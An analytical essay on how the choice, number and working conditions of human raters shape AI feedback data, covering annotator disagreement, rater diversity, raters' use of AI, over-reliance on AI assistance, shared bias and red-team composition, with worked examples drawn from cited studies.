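The jurors' votes are only predictions. Gordon and colleagues' full model, which took account of individual raters as well as their characteristics, did substantially better than a version that used characteristics alone. So it is safer to fill a seat for an older Black woman with predictions for actual raters who fit that description than with a guess based on the description. But if the data include only two such raters, the predictions for the whole group will reflect their personal quirks.

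### How many raters each item needs

Preserving disagreement takes more labels per item than the usual three to five. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled existing ratings to estimate how many are needed. They simulated one AI model that answered like the human raters and a worse one with 30% of its answers altered at random. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings at which a statistical test could distinguish the two, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that total.

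| Ratings resampled | Comparing the most common labels | Comparing the full spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| DICES safety ratings | 40 per item, 5,000 in total | 100 per item, 1,000 in total |
| Toxicity ratings | 1 per item, 2,500 in total | 20 per item, 1,000 in total |

Comparing the full spread of labels took fewer ratings overall than comparing the most common labels, but many more per item. The advantage grew when the worse model had only 20% of its answers altered. In that case, comparing the spread on DICES detected the difference between the models with 2,500 ratings, while comparing the most common labels failed even with 50,000. Pandita and colleagues tried at most 100 ratings per item, so the best number for DICES may be higher than that.

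The low figures for toxicity may be misleading. Those comments had only about five real ratings each, and resampling five ratings can't recover opinions that none of the five people held. When the researchers cut DICES down to five raters, its results resembled the toxicity results.

Earlier work by the same group found that a little over 10 ratings per item could be enough, but it treated every label as independent of the labels on other items. In practice, a strict rater is strict on many items, so adding items doesn't cancel that person's influence. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for this, the best number of ratings per item for measuring the spread of the DICES labels rose from 40 to 100.

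Even 100 raters may be too few to learn what one group thinks of one item. The 70% of Black raters who called the lynching exchange unsafe were 16 people out of 23, so the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 80 Black raters. If Black raters made up 20% of the pool, a developer recruiting at random would need about 400 raters for that one item, whereas a developer recruiting Black raters directly would need only the 80.

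## How the choice of raters changes a trained model

Raters can disagree a lot about a reply without much affecting the model a developer trains on their answers. How much raters affect the model depends on who they are, how the developer combines their judgments and which replies they see.

### Who supplies feedback now

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with feedback from about 40 contractors. AI companies now draw on several much larger groups.

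Some raters are crowd workers. Anthropic uses data work platforms to find workers who choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave, according to ConductAtlas's quotation from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a report that accompanies a new model). Other raters work for agencies. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors. Some of these contractors reviewed ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI, and several lost the job for using AI tools themselves. Schwartz notes in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026) that Google has thousands of quality raters who help test its search and AI results.

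Companies including OpenAI and Meta also recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists through brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI. Most data workers probably earn far less. The median wage was $15 an hour among the 160 American data workers surveyed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union.

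Many professionals now do more than score replies. 凤凰网 describes a former freelance journalist, called by the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer good. On a later project, she judged whether a chatbot used the right tone with users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam.

Members of the public also supply preferences. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that works like Arena and collects prompts and votes in French. Its developers may later give visitors the option of sharing some broad facts about themselves.

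Much about these pools isn't public. In its statement, Anthropic doesn't name the platforms or say how many workers they supply or from which countries. Katya's managers referred to the company that would use her work only as "the client". Outsiders can therefore roughly estimate the size of the workforce, but they can't tell whose judgments went into a particular model.

### One model, different raters

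Researchers can measure the effect of raters directly by training copies of one model on feedback from different groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people, 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany (seven didn't say). Each person read five AI replies to prompts about gender and rated how much they agreed that each was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful, which gave 27,375 ratings.

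Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies "18% less toxic" than women did. This figure and the similar ones for other groups refer to odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If 40% of women agree that a reply is toxic, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Odds 18% lower are 0.55, which means about 35% of men agree. The table converts all seven statistically significant differences the same way.

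| Group, compared with | Quality | Change in odds of agreeing | Share agreeing if 40% of the comparison group do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, with women | Toxic | −18% | 35% |
| Men, with women | Stereotyped | −21% | 35% |
| Conservatives, with liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 46% |
| Conservatives, with liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 46% |
| Black, with White | Emotionally aware | +44% | 49% |
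| Black, with White | Sensitive | +58% | 51% |
| Aged 51–60, with 18–30 | Helpful | −41% | 28% |

These seven differences come from 70 comparisons. All are significant at about the 1% level or better. Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one such result in 70 comparisons, so most of the seven are probably real. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

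The researchers then trained copies of seven small open models on one group's ratings at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups being compared. Models trained on women's ratings wrote replies that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of models trained on men's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware replies by about 5 percentage points, as did training on White instead of Black participants' ratings.

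The last two results seem to conflict with the table, where conservatives and Black participants rated more replies as emotionally aware. This is probably because another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' replies. If a group rates more replies as emotionally aware than GPT-4o-mini does, training on that group's ratings will reward some replies that GPT-4o-mini then scores low. The scores are therefore evidence that the trained models differed, but not that one group judged emotional awareness better. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time on 50 replies, but that check didn't compare its scores with the standards of the groups in the study.

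It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the groups and how much from the particular people in them. Any two sets of raters would produce slightly different models. The seven models gave consistent results, but they all learned from the same ratings, so chance differences in who was recruited would have affected all of them. Training separate models on ratings from two random halves of the raters would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

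In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used no raters for training. Instead, they had AI models turn each respondent's answers to a long-running international survey of values into everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They then trained a separate copy of one Llama model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. On 900 new dilemmas, the copies matched their countries' profiles in a different study of cultural values more closely than strong alternatives did, with errors up to 27.7% smaller.

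People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' replies more typical of their country's values. They saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. They judged which replies were typical, not which they preferred.

Training a model for a country doesn't always have the intended effect. *Population Fidelity* (2026) tested how well models reproduce the survey answers of different populations before and after cultural training. German training improved the match in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%. Even within Germany, it improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons, and Mexican training did no better in Mexico.

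### The same raters, combined differently

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and varied how they processed the toxicity ratings. Each reply had about three ratings on a five-point scale, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of replies.

| What the model learned from | Labels available | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 1,761 | 0.229 |
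| The majority rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | about 250 | 0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority rating. Part of that advantage could come from having three times as many labels. Comparing averages with majorities is fairer because both give one label per reply, and averages still did much better. If three people rate a reply 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, but there is no majority, so the researchers picked one of the three ratings at random. Ties like this may explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one rater. Unanimous ratings did poorly, but this is weak evidence against requiring agreement, because the requirement left so few replies.

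Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. The reduction was 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two (toxic or not toxic). The researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers from the five-point scale, and they dropped neutral answers from the two-point version, so people who rated on a two-point scale might have given different results.

Switching from majority labels to all the ratings changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between men's and women's feedback. A developer who recruits widely and then keeps only the majority's answer may lose more by discarding the other ratings than they gained by recruiting widely.

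### Differences between people, countries and topics

To compare many kinds of rater, researchers need to know who gave each judgment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 AI models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants chose what to talk about, saw replies from up to four unnamed models and rated them with a slider. They also filled in a survey about their background and values.

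People's preferences differed even when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked. Model rankings also varied with the topic. The small open model Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these shifts may be noise, because the order of the top ten models was unstable even among random samples of 100 people.

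Later collections are larger and cover more languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare theirs, called Community Alignment, with PRISM and with an older dataset from Anthropic:

| | Anthropic (2022) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
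| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters because when two people answer different prompts, a developer can't tell whether their answers differ because of the people or the prompts. None of the three collections comes close to covering the world. More than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States and Britain, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, and only two of Community Alignment's five countries, Brazil and India, lie outside North America and Europe. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers 22 Arab countries, but through a single professional language service, so its annotators could share training and instructions even if they live in different countries.

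Before building their dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose among replies written to express different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom, and their preferences varied widely within every country. But Agarwal and colleagues could tell which of five countries someone came from 89% of the time from all that person's survey answers, compared with 20% by guessing.

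Both findings can be true because small differences add up. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another answer yes to a question. Guessing someone's country from that one answer works only 55% of the time. If answers are independent, counting a person's yeses across 100 such questions identifies their country about 84% of the time. A rater's country may therefore be a weak predictor of their view of a single reply, while a model trained on thousands of replies still picks up the difference.

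### Raters can choose only from what they see

Zhang and colleagues give the example of users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One group would like a reply that draws on their faith, and another would prefer a secular one. If all the replies on the screen are secular, both groups have to choose a secular reply, and the developer learns nothing about this difference.

Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models, answering in English, covered only 41% of the preferences in their survey. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies from one model included a reply that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

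The researchers then trained models on both ordinary and deliberately varied replies. To isolate the effect of the replies, they used an AI judge instead of people to pick the reply that better matched a given set of values. Models trained on ordinary replies expressed those values little more than the original models did, while those trained on varied replies beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Recruiting people with different values therefore has little effect on training if the replies they compare are all alike.

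### Two reasons for a broad pool

People who favour a broad pool of raters often do so for one of two reasons. The first is that raters with different backgrounds may share fewer mistakes, so their combined judgment is more often right. The second is that a model affects many people, who should have a say in how it behaves. Kirk and colleagues describe their dataset as motivated by "participation as justice".

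The two reasons for including more varied raters call for different evidence: an experiment on errors to show that they catch more mistakes, and a moral argument to show that they deserve a say. Suppose a developer finds that 500 people from one city check facts as accurately as 500 people from the whole country. That removes the accuracy argument for recruiting nationally, but people elsewhere can still object if the city alone decides how the model talks about abortion. Now suppose the national pool is more accurate. The developer might get the same improvement by hiring people from more varied professions within the city, which would give nobody elsewhere a say.

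How votes should be counted depends on why the raters are included. If the aim is accuracy, the votes of more reliable raters should count for more. If raters take part because they are entitled to, there is a strong case for counting their votes equally. A few people with unusual knowledge may be enough to prevent a shared mistake, but they can't give a large population much of a say.

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels that each picked their favourite model, then calculated how well the choice suited everyone else. Panels of 100 White people tended to pick models that the population as a whole rated higher than those picked by panels of 100 representative people, but people who weren't White were worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the White panel, even though it excludes the people its choice makes worse off.

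Ali and colleagues conclude from their experiments that inclusive approaches make models safer. Their strongest evidence is that using every rating worked better than using only the majority's, but the same people supplied both sets, so this doesn't support recruiting a wider range of people. When they did vary the raters, the scores, taken at face value, would favour using only women for the lowest toxicity and only liberal or White raters for emotional awareness. Few people would accept that as a reason to exclude everyone else. It is better to defend including other people on the grounds that they are entitled to be included than to rely on a safety benefit that the experiments didn't test.

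A developer may invite raters for their knowledge or because the model's replies affect them, and both reasons can favor the same people. For example, the people a reply insults may be both the most affected and the most likely to notice the insult. A developer who invites them for their knowledge should check whether they find faults that others miss. If the developer invites them because they are affected, it should check whether their answers change what the model does.

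### Cost, conflicting targets and written standards

The research collections suggest that a broad pool of raters can be cheap. PRISM's 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or roughly £16,000 in total, and Ali and colleagues spent about $6,000 on participants. Costs rise quickly when a developer needs many ratings per reply in several languages. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour. Some raters may also be hard to find. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't test their models with people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe because their recruitment platform had too few participants there.

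A more serious objection is that a mixed pool asks one model to do incompatible things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will score A higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. If $\beta$ is the strength of that restraint and $P_0$ the model's original probabilities, the ideal result is

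$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

If both replies were equally likely at first and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio of A to B becomes about 57 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time even though 40% of the raters preferred B. It would write A and B in the raters' proportions only with a much stronger restraint, $\beta = 1$.

One model is unlikely to suit everybody. In the simulation with PRISM's American participants, even the most popular model was people's first choice at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others. A developer can let users choose a model or train separate versions for different groups. *PLURAL* trains separate versions for countries, as does *PALMs* (2026), which uses Community Alignment. These versions fit a country as a whole better than they fit individuals, because preferences vary so much within each country.

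Some developers rely on a written standard instead of a vote. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions that the company's constitution for its models includes hard constraints, which the models must follow even if they consider them unethical. A written standard gives the model a consistent target, and outsiders can criticise it if it is published. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles may reflect the values of the few people who write them. A developer can answer this objection by involving the public in the drafting, as Anthropic did in a 2023 experiment. Affected people then give their views on the rule itself, and raters only need to apply it accurately.

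The case for experts is strongest when a question has a checkable answer, as when journalists judged news articles better than lay raters did. Many of the professionals who now train models work on less clear-cut material. According to 凤凰网, companies pay them to write criteria because there is no objective test of whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. An analyst can spot a wrong assumption about interest rates, but has no special authority on whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving person with religion.

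Expert knowledge can still inform such choices. Kirk and colleagues note that some participants want AI models to seem human despite evidence that this can harm users. A psychologist can explain the risks to those participants, who can then decide whether they still want models to seem human.

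## Errors raters share through tools, instructions and working conditions

Raters who differ in age, sex, race and politics can still make the same mistakes if they take their answers from the same source, work under the same pressures, or check claims in the same flawed way.

### Raters who use AI themselves

Contractors training OpenAI's models have been fired for using AI to do the work, some after being caught by other contractors hired to review it. Cox (2026) interviewed people on these projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the technology site 404 Media. One said colleagues used AI "all the time", and another admitted using it. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says it bans language models from this work and removes anyone it catches using them. These accounts show that some raters use AI, but not how many do or whether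 they use the same assistant.

Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, because the project's rules describe them as unreliable. The reviewers' checks can catch a rater who pastes in a chatbot's critique, but are much less likely to catch one who asks a chatbot which reply is better and then writes the comments themselves.

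Cox also spoke to a contractor who sometimes chose replies at random. Random choices make that rater less accurate, but they are unrelated to other raters' mistakes, so a large enough group of careful raters will outvote them. A rater who copies a good chatbot may become more accurate while making the same mistakes as everyone else who copies it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Whether it helps for raters to use different chatbots depends on how often the models are wrong on the same items. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) compared how people and 18 language models rated the likelihood that news headlines were real. Half the headlines were genuine. In the other half, the researchers had swapped the groups, so that a headline about men being better off than women, for example, became one about women being better off than men.

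Abels and Lenaerts measured similarity with the Q-statistic, which compares two raters at a time:

$$Q = \frac{N_{11}N_{00} - N_{10}N_{01}}{N_{11}N_{00} + N_{10}N_{01}}$$

$N_{11}$ is the number of headlines both raters judge correctly, and $N_{00}$ is the number both get wrong. $N_{10}$ and $N_{01}$ count the headlines that only the first or only the second rater gets right. If two raters are both right on 40 headlines and both wrong on 30, and each is the only one right on another 15, then $Q$ is (1,200 − 225) / (1,200 + 225), or 0.68. $Q$ would be about 0 for independent raters.

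The average $Q$ was 0.387 between people, 0.855 between models, and 0.548 in groups containing both. These values are higher than the error correlation $r$ would be for the same raters. Two people with a $Q$ of 0.387 who are each right on 55% of headlines, the average for people in this experiment, have an error correlation of about 0.20. Two models with a $Q$ of 0.855 and the average model accuracy of 61% have an error correlation of about 0.56. If every pair had these correlations, the effective number of raters in a group of eight would be 3.3 for people and 1.6 for models.

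Combining eight people's ratings raised accuracy from 55% to 61.1%, while combining eight models' ratings raised it from 61% to 65.2%. (The researchers' summary describes this as majority voting, but the full paper describes a simple average.) A majority vote of eight independent voters, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be 60.8% accurate if each voter were 55% accurate, and 72.9% accurate if each were 61% accurate. So the people gained about as much as independent voters would have, and the models gained much less. The comparison is rough because an average also takes account of how sure each rater was.

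Combining the models could even create a bias that most of them did not clearly have. Only a minority of the models showed a significant gender bias on the altered headlines about men and women, but the models' average did. Averaging preserves small leanings in the same direction while canceling out the random variation that hides them in a single model.

| Group of eight | Simple average | Weights fitted to each topic |
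|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Best-scoring models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and best-scoring models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

The researchers picked the "best-scoring" models by their results on a general knowledge test. In the last column, they used other headlines with known answers to learn whose ratings to weight more heavily on age, ethnicity and gender. People were less accurate individually than randomly chosen models, but overtook them with this weighting because people's ratings differed enough for it to help.

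Raters gain less from using different chatbots when the chatbots make similar errors. If raters all follow the same chatbot on a random half of their items, and it is as accurate as they are, their errors have a correlation of 0.25, as in the earlier example. If each rater uses a different chatbot and the chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the correlation between raters' errors falls to 0.25 × 0.56, or 0.14. A very large pool is then equivalent to about seven independent raters instead of four. The models in the experiment date from the time of GPT-4o, so the correlation between current models' errors may be different.

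### Assistance that raters trust too much

Some developers give raters an AI assistant on purpose. Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict as a measure of confidence.

The AI fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while the raters' most common answer was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' answers for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. If the raters had copied their answers from the fact-checker, combining the two would not have improved accuracy.

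The researchers then tried nine kinds of help, with about 72 raters for each. The table shows how six of them affected raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, compared with having no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better | No clear change |
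| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict together with its confidence or its reasoning. If such a display lowered each rater's accuracy from 62% to 45% on the sentences the AI gets wrong, the majority verdict of five raters judging independently would fall from 72% accuracy to 41% on those sentences.

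Of the nine forms of assistance tested, only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy on the difficult sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. With nine tests, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. In a larger follow-up with the same form of assistance, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy. However, Jain and colleagues compared this with the 89.3% that unassisted raters had achieved in the first round, and the pool of raters had gained practice since then.

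Practice probably explains part of the improvement, because in a later round the combination reached 90.3% with unassisted raters. In that round, quotations no longer helped, and raters who saw all of the assistant's output, including its verdict and confidence, did worse than unassisted raters. Developers therefore need to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted raters from the same period.

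### Advice from several AIs at once

A rater might consult several AIs and trust them only when they agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use such panels. Each of the 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. They answered first, then saw predictions from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answers. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right exactly 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

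Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers brought no further benefit. The next table shows how often, on average, participants kept a correct first answer when most of a three-member panel was wrong.

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two of three wrong |
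|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Participants found it much easier to keep a correct answer when one adviser agreed with them. Part of the difference may come from the profiles themselves, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose when the advisers would agree. A profile that misleads all three advisers may also make participants less sure of their own answers.

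Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right in 93% of the cases where they all agree. If they are copies of one another, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time. Someone who sees three matching answers can't tell whether the advisers are independent, and the main experiment suggests that language models are often closer to copies. Making the advisers seem more human did not increase their influence on average.

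### Instructions and strain

Raters on the same project also share instructions. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI contractors work from the same guides. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise several replies. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". If most raters took this to mean more warmth than users like, they would agree with one another and the model would learn to be too warm. Cox's reporting does not show that the guide has misled raters.

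Abels and Lenaerts measured how the wording of a question affects AI raters. The models judged headlines most accurately when asked how likely a headline was to be true, and clearly less accurately when the question used "fake", "false" or "altered" instead. A developer who sends the same badly worded question to every model can therefore make all of them less accurate.

Raters also share working conditions. The Communications Workers of America report on American data workers lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics, inadequate training and a lack of mental health protections. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that such conditions could change which replies people prefer. They define a rater's state as the person's current mood, attention and self-control. They use the term "rater state shift" for a lasting change in this state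 during the work, and "rater state confound" for a recorded preference that reflects the state instead of a stable judgment of the reply. If the same conditions affect many raters in the same way, the result is "correlated rater state bias".

Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a measured reply and an immediately reassuring one, but strained raters choose the reassuring one 70% of the time. If raters are strained for 40% of the judgments, the reassuring reply gets 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70%, or 58% of the votes. Collecting more votes under these conditions would only make the estimate of 58% more precise. Training can then exaggerate the preference, as in the earlier example where 60% of raters preferred a reply and the model wrote it 98% of the time.

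This arithmetic holds even if each rater's strain is independent of the others', because it depends on strain being common and pushing choices in one direction. If raters are also strained at the same times, their votes provide less independent information, which is a separate problem.

The calculation depends on a shift that nobody has yet shown in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis, five testable predictions, a protocol for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study. They also propose features of a model's replies, such as how soon and how strongly it validates the user's feelings, as possible signs of the bias, but they have not yet established that these features measure it reliably. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content or moderate websites. People who compare replies could be under similar strain if they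 also do that work, or if comparing replies itself exposes them to distressing material.

Public datasets seldom record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier, so outsiders can't easily test whether fatigue shifts raters' choices in the same direction. A developer could test this by randomly varying shift lengths and repeating some comparisons at the beginning and end of each shift. A shared shift as raters tired would be much stronger evidence than an unusually reassuring model, which could have many other causes.

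### Looking for confirmation

Raters who follow every rule still see the AI's answer, because they have to judge it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how seeing an AI's answer affects people's research. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions over several weeks, each with two possible answers, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and estimated again.

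GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74%, so their research did no better than accepting every GPT-4 answer. About half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, and they were right on 73%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

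Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One participant who accepted a wrong answer about hearsay evidence said they had seen "no reasoning that pointed to Option B".

Someone who finds no contradiction can have good reason to become more confident in the AI's answer. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction 40% of the time when the AI is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Someone who starts 75% confident should go up to 83% after finding none and down to 27% after finding one. But when the AI is wrong, participants' average confidence should fall, to about 60% in this example, because the large drops outweigh the small rises. In the experiment it rose, so participants seem to have given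 too much weight to finding nothing, or to material that supported only part of the answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group that did the research without first seeing the AI's answer. Part of the rise could come from misleading material online or from how hard it is for a layperson to understand surgery. With only 12 wrong answers, a few unusual questions could also have a large effect on the result. Whatever the cause, the same 12 answers shifted people's judgments in the same direction, so recruiting raters from more varied backgrounds would not necessarily have helped.

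Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on AI if they had to decide before seeing its advice. Recchia's participants did give a first estimate, but an estimate offers little protection if it is mostly a guess. Having some raters research the question before they see the AI's answer would be a stronger safeguard.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On factual questions, participants were most accurate when they didn't consult the model, and less accurate in longer conversations. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This improves the combined score as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it doesn't help them notice mistakes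 on subjects they know nothing about. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people and harder questions, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time.

### Allowing for shared bias when raters agree

A developer who sees several raters agree has to consider two explanations: the label is correct, or a shared bias favours a wrong one. Dawid and Skene's method for estimating reliability from votes ignores the second. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a method that keeps track of both. In its simplest form, the probability that a further check supports the current label is

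$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(2z-1)w + ud]}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not, $u$ is 1 if the shared bias is active and 0 if not, $w$ is how informative a check is, and $d$ is how strongly the bias favours the label. If $w = 1$ and $d = 2$, a check supports a correct label 73% of the time when the bias is inactive and a wrong label equally often when the bias is active, so more checks of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases.

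Suppose that before any checks, the label had a 50% chance of being correct and the bias a 30% chance of being active, and that 15 out of 20 checks then support the label. A method that treats the checks as independent would give the label a 99.995% probability of being correct. JABER gives it about 70%, and that figure would stay the same if further checks supported the label at the same rate. To become more certain, the developer needs a judgment that the bias affects differently. JABER chooses the next step by comparing the costs of another check, a fresh label, a final decision by an arbitrator, accepting the current label and leaving the item unresolved, planning several steps ahead.

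Yang and colleagues tested this on factual claims by planting a shared bias. For each claim, they gave the AI judges the same background text, which could be misleading. For a claim about *The Hobbit*, the text gave the publication date as 22 September 1937 instead of 21 September. A check and a fresh label both supported the wrong answer, and JABER then estimated that this answer was 76% likely to be correct. It still sent the claim to an arbitrator, another AI model, which searched for evidence without seeing the misleading text and corrected the answer.

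JABER and four other methods made no errors on the 40 test claims, and the version that ignored shared bias made only one. With so few claims, a method that makes no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 7%. The difference in total cost was clearer, with JABER's 2.7% lower than that of a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. But when Yang and colleagues reduced the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER's total cost was 19% higher than that version's.

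Their analysis of existing AI judgments is stronger evidence that the problem is real. In a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, further judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was correct and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong, so agreement was almost useless for telling whether the first choice was correct. In another dataset, which rated how relevant documents were to a search, support was 17 percentage points more common for correct labels than for wrong ones.

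All the judges in the test on factual claims were AI models, so it is unclear how well the method would work with people. The method also needs estimates of how informative each kind of judgment is and how strongly the bias affects it. Yang and colleagues based their estimates on 16 other claims with known answers. In a test on health questions, the estimates of how accurate fresh labels would be were too low, and JABER left every question unresolved even though the fresh labels were right 80% of the time.

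## The make-up of red teams

On a red team, one person who notices a problem that everyone else has missed can be enough to expose it, because the developer can examine any fault that a tester reports. If the group voted instead, that person would usually be outvoted. A red team therefore needs testers who together can find many kinds of faults. Testers who find nothing cost money but don't cancel out anyone else's discovery.

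Suppose only people with a particular background, such as speakers of a certain language, can notice a fault. They make up 10% of the population, and each of them has a 30% chance of finding it during the test. If a share $s$ of the population has the background, each of those people finds the fault with probability $d$, and the developer picks $n$ testers at random who work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

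$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - (1 - sd)^n$$

A group of 20 people without the background never finds the fault. A group of 20 drawn at random finds it about 46% of the time, and a group of five recruited for their background finds it about 83% of the time. The developer would need 59 random testers to match those five.

The five do well only because the developer already knew which background mattered. Suppose there are ten faults, each visible to a different tenth of the population. Twenty testers from one of these groups can find at most one fault. Twenty testers chosen at random find 4.6 on average, and two from each group find 5.1. When a developer doesn't know where the faults are, avoiding a uniform team matters much more than balancing the team exactly.

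### Faults that take technical skill

A broad team does worse than a team of specialists when a flaw is hard to find without training. If a security specialist has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw and an untrained person has a 0.2% chance, five specialists will find it 67% of the time and a hundred untrained people only 18%.

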